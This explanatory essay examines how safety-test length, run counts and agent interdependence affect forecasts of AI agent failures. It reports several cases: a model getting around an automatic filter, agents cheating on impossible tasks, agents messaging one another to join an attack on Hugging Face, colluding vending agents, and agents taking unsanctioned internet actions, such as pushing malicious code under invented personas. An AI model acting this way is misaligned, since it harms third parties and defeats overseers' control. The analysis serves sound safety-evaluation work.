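OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. If the server agent is told never to delete customer records, it might therefore obey on day 1 but forget by day 20. The hazard rate would then rise during the run, and one-hour tests would make the agent look safer than it is. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned on longer runs, but only long tests can confirm such an improvement.

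In another case, an automatic filter blocked an unwanted action, and the model found a way around the filter. OpenAI points out that every step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. Testers who grade each step separately could therefore miss the failure. OpenAI's new monitor looks at the whole run so far for this reason, and can pause the run and alert the user.

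OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when their runs resemble real ones in kind and length. For the server agent, that means full 30-day runs, and 59 of them take 42,480 machine hours. OpenAI instead collects some of the evidence through limited, monitored deployment, where runs have their natural length and staff can pause the model.

The post gives no failure rates or number of runs. OpenAI writes that it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The true rate could still be about 3% per run if the model completed 100 independent runs in that time, or about 0.03% if it completed 10,000. Either rate would be for the model together with its monitor, which may have stopped some runs before anything serious happened.

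To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is good evidence about known failures, but much weaker evidence about how often the model will fail in new ways, which is what the original tests had missed.

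### When failures occur within a run

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how far into a run agents fail. A simulated user tries to talk an agent into breaking a company's rules, for instance into sending a confidential report to an outsider. The user often begins with harmless requests and adapts each message to the agent's last reply. The benchmark contains more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns.

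Asif and colleagues show when the violation happened in 16 runs that ended in one. None of the runs had failed by turn 4, so a test that stopped there would have recorded all 16 as safe. Three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11, 13 by turn 13 and all 16 by turn 19.

Sixteen runs are too few to support a very strong claim. By the zero-failure bound, at 95% confidence, up to 17% of runs like these could still fail within four turns. That 17% is a share of the runs that eventually fail, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail overall.

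Asif and colleagues measured that separately by limiting the number of turns. Averaging their results over the 13 models gives the first column of figures:

| Turns allowed | Average of 13 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 12% | 1% | 35% |
| 8 | 17% | 2% | 47% |
| Full length | 22% | 4% | 58% |

On average, four-turn tests revealed about half of the violations that full-length tests did, so using the four-turn rate for whole conversations would be too optimistic. But assuming that the first-turn failure rate applies to every turn overestimates failures. Mistral Large 3 failed 18% of one-turn tests. With a constant 18% chance of failure per turn, it would have failed 80% of eight-turn tests, rather than the 47% it did fail. As with METR's tasks, a mixture of easy and hard scenarios could explain why the failure rate grows more slowly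 than a constant hazard predicts.

The table is hard to reconcile with the 16 runs. If half of all violations happen within four turns, the chance that 16 randomly chosen violations would all come later is about 1 in 65,000. The 16 runs may be unusual, or a four-turn test may differ from the first four turns of a longer one. The simulated user's instructions include the current turn and the maximum number of turns, so it may make its forbidden request sooner in a shorter test. If so, testers can't work out when failures happen in long runs by comparing short tests of different lengths.

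The violation rate also depended on whether the simulated user could adapt to the agent's replies. When the user couldn't see them, the share of runs with a violation fell from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o. A test that replays a fixed list of user messages could therefore underestimate the risk even if it is long enough.

Failures can also come long after their cause. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered material, such as files, tools and stored notes, that agents would read while doing harmless tasks. In 10,000 runs where this led to an unsafe action, the agent typically first read the altered material 23% of the way through the run. The first unsafe action came a median of 64% of the way through, and a median of 37 actions after the agent had read the material.

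In more than half of these runs, a tester who stopped halfway through would have seen no unsafe action, although most of the agents had by then read the material that would lead to one. The timings come only from successful attacks in which the agent took further actions before the unsafe one. They show that long delays are possible, but they don't show how common such delays are among failures in ordinary use.

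### A simulated year of business

Runs of 15 turns or 100 actions are still far shorter than a month of work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business that an agent runs over millions of tokens. Every subtask is deliberately very simple, so that a failure would point to trouble staying on course over a long period. Performance often got worse as the runs went on.

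Some runs collapsed completely, with no clear link to when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent is safe just because its history still fits in the window. Chen and colleagues also treat task length and context window size as independent in their survey of long tasks. An agent can do a long task with a small window if its software keeps summarising what has happened, and one with a large window can still lose track of its goal.

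Andon Labs has since released a harder version with unreliable suppliers and other complications. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary page by the research organisation Epoch AI, each run simulates a year, and the published score is an average over five runs per model.

Five runs are far too few to measure occasional collapses. A model that collapses in one run out of ten on average would have a 59% chance of completing all five without a collapse. The average can also hide a collapse. Four runs that each earned $10,000 and one that earned nothing have the same average as five that each earned $8,000, but a business owner would want to know which had happened.

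*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several sites, also tracks how performance changes over time, because final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Tracking results over time is more useful for extrapolation than recording only the final one. If profits begin to fall in month 3, a tester can see that the first two months were a poor guide, which the year-end balance alone would not show.

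In August 2026, Andon Labs released results from a version in which several agents compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email one another and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent's balance in this version depends on its competitors, so it could be quite different against other models or alone.

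### Agents that influence one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack grew out of a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but these agents discovered that they could leave messages for others in a system that all of them used to install software. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in, and about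 700 eventually took part.

The failure rate depends on which agents you count. The 700 agents that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of all those launched, but 58% of those that used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers.

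All 1,200 agents read the same board and learned of the same way in, so for predicting how many agents would join in during another large test, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Treating the agents as independent would give a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points for the 58%, which would be badly misleading for that prediction.

An invented example shows what shared causes do to a forecast. Suppose testers run agents one at a time, each in a newly built environment, and find that 0.1% of them misbehave. A company then runs 1,000 agents together. The same test result is compatible with three very different situations:

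| What connects the 1,000 agents | Average number that misbehave | Chance that at least one does | Chance that 100 or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each has its own 0.1% chance | 1 | 63% | practically zero |
| A shared flaw: present in 0.1% of environments, and makes every agent misbehave | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Messages: each has a 0.1% chance of starting, and 600 take part if any does | about 380 | 63% | 63% |

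When agents share a flaw, a forecast from isolated runs correctly predicts the average number of agents that fail, but it greatly overstates how often at least one fails and misses the possibility that they all fail at once. When agents can influence each other through messages, the forecast gives the right chance of an incident but underestimates the average number of agents involved by a factor of almost 400. The Hugging Face incident had elements of both cases, because the agents shared infrastructure as well as information.

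Running isolated agents for longer would not fix this. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For instance, some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that gave the others information. The attack also began more than two days after the first message on the main board, so a one-hour test of the whole group would probably have missed it too.

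To forecast such failures directly, testers would have to run whole groups of agents for a realistic time and count each group as one run. The 59 failure-free runs needed for a 5% limit would then require 59 groups, or 59,000 agents if each group has 1,000. Keeping the agents properly separated, and testing that separation, would probably take less work than measuring what happens without it.

### Counting runs instead of actions

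Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

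Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 16%, which overstates the chance that a run goes wrong, because an agent that has created one fake identity is much more likely to create a second. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The counts for each model show the clustering. (The intervals treat runs as independent.)

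| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10% to 36%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) | 0 |

If the 17 actions by Mythos 5 had fallen at random on its 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs instead of nine. The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, and would have been about 3.4% if each model had kept its failure rate but all had been given the same number of runs. A company that wants to use Mythos 5 should start from that model's 21%. The five models without an incident averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

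Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than the number of runs. If it were half the number of runs, the intervals would be about 40% wider. Resetting the test environment between runs would not have removed this dependence, because the messages were on the public internet.

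AISI also stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. Any agent that was still working and had done nothing wrong by then counts as a clean run, although it might have misbehaved later. The 8.2% could therefore understate the share of runs that would have gone wrong if AISI had let them all finish.

The test conditions also limit the forecast. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. Impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face incident too, so the rate of misbehaviour in deployment may depend heavily on how often agents get tasks they cannot complete. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed. AISI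 says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.
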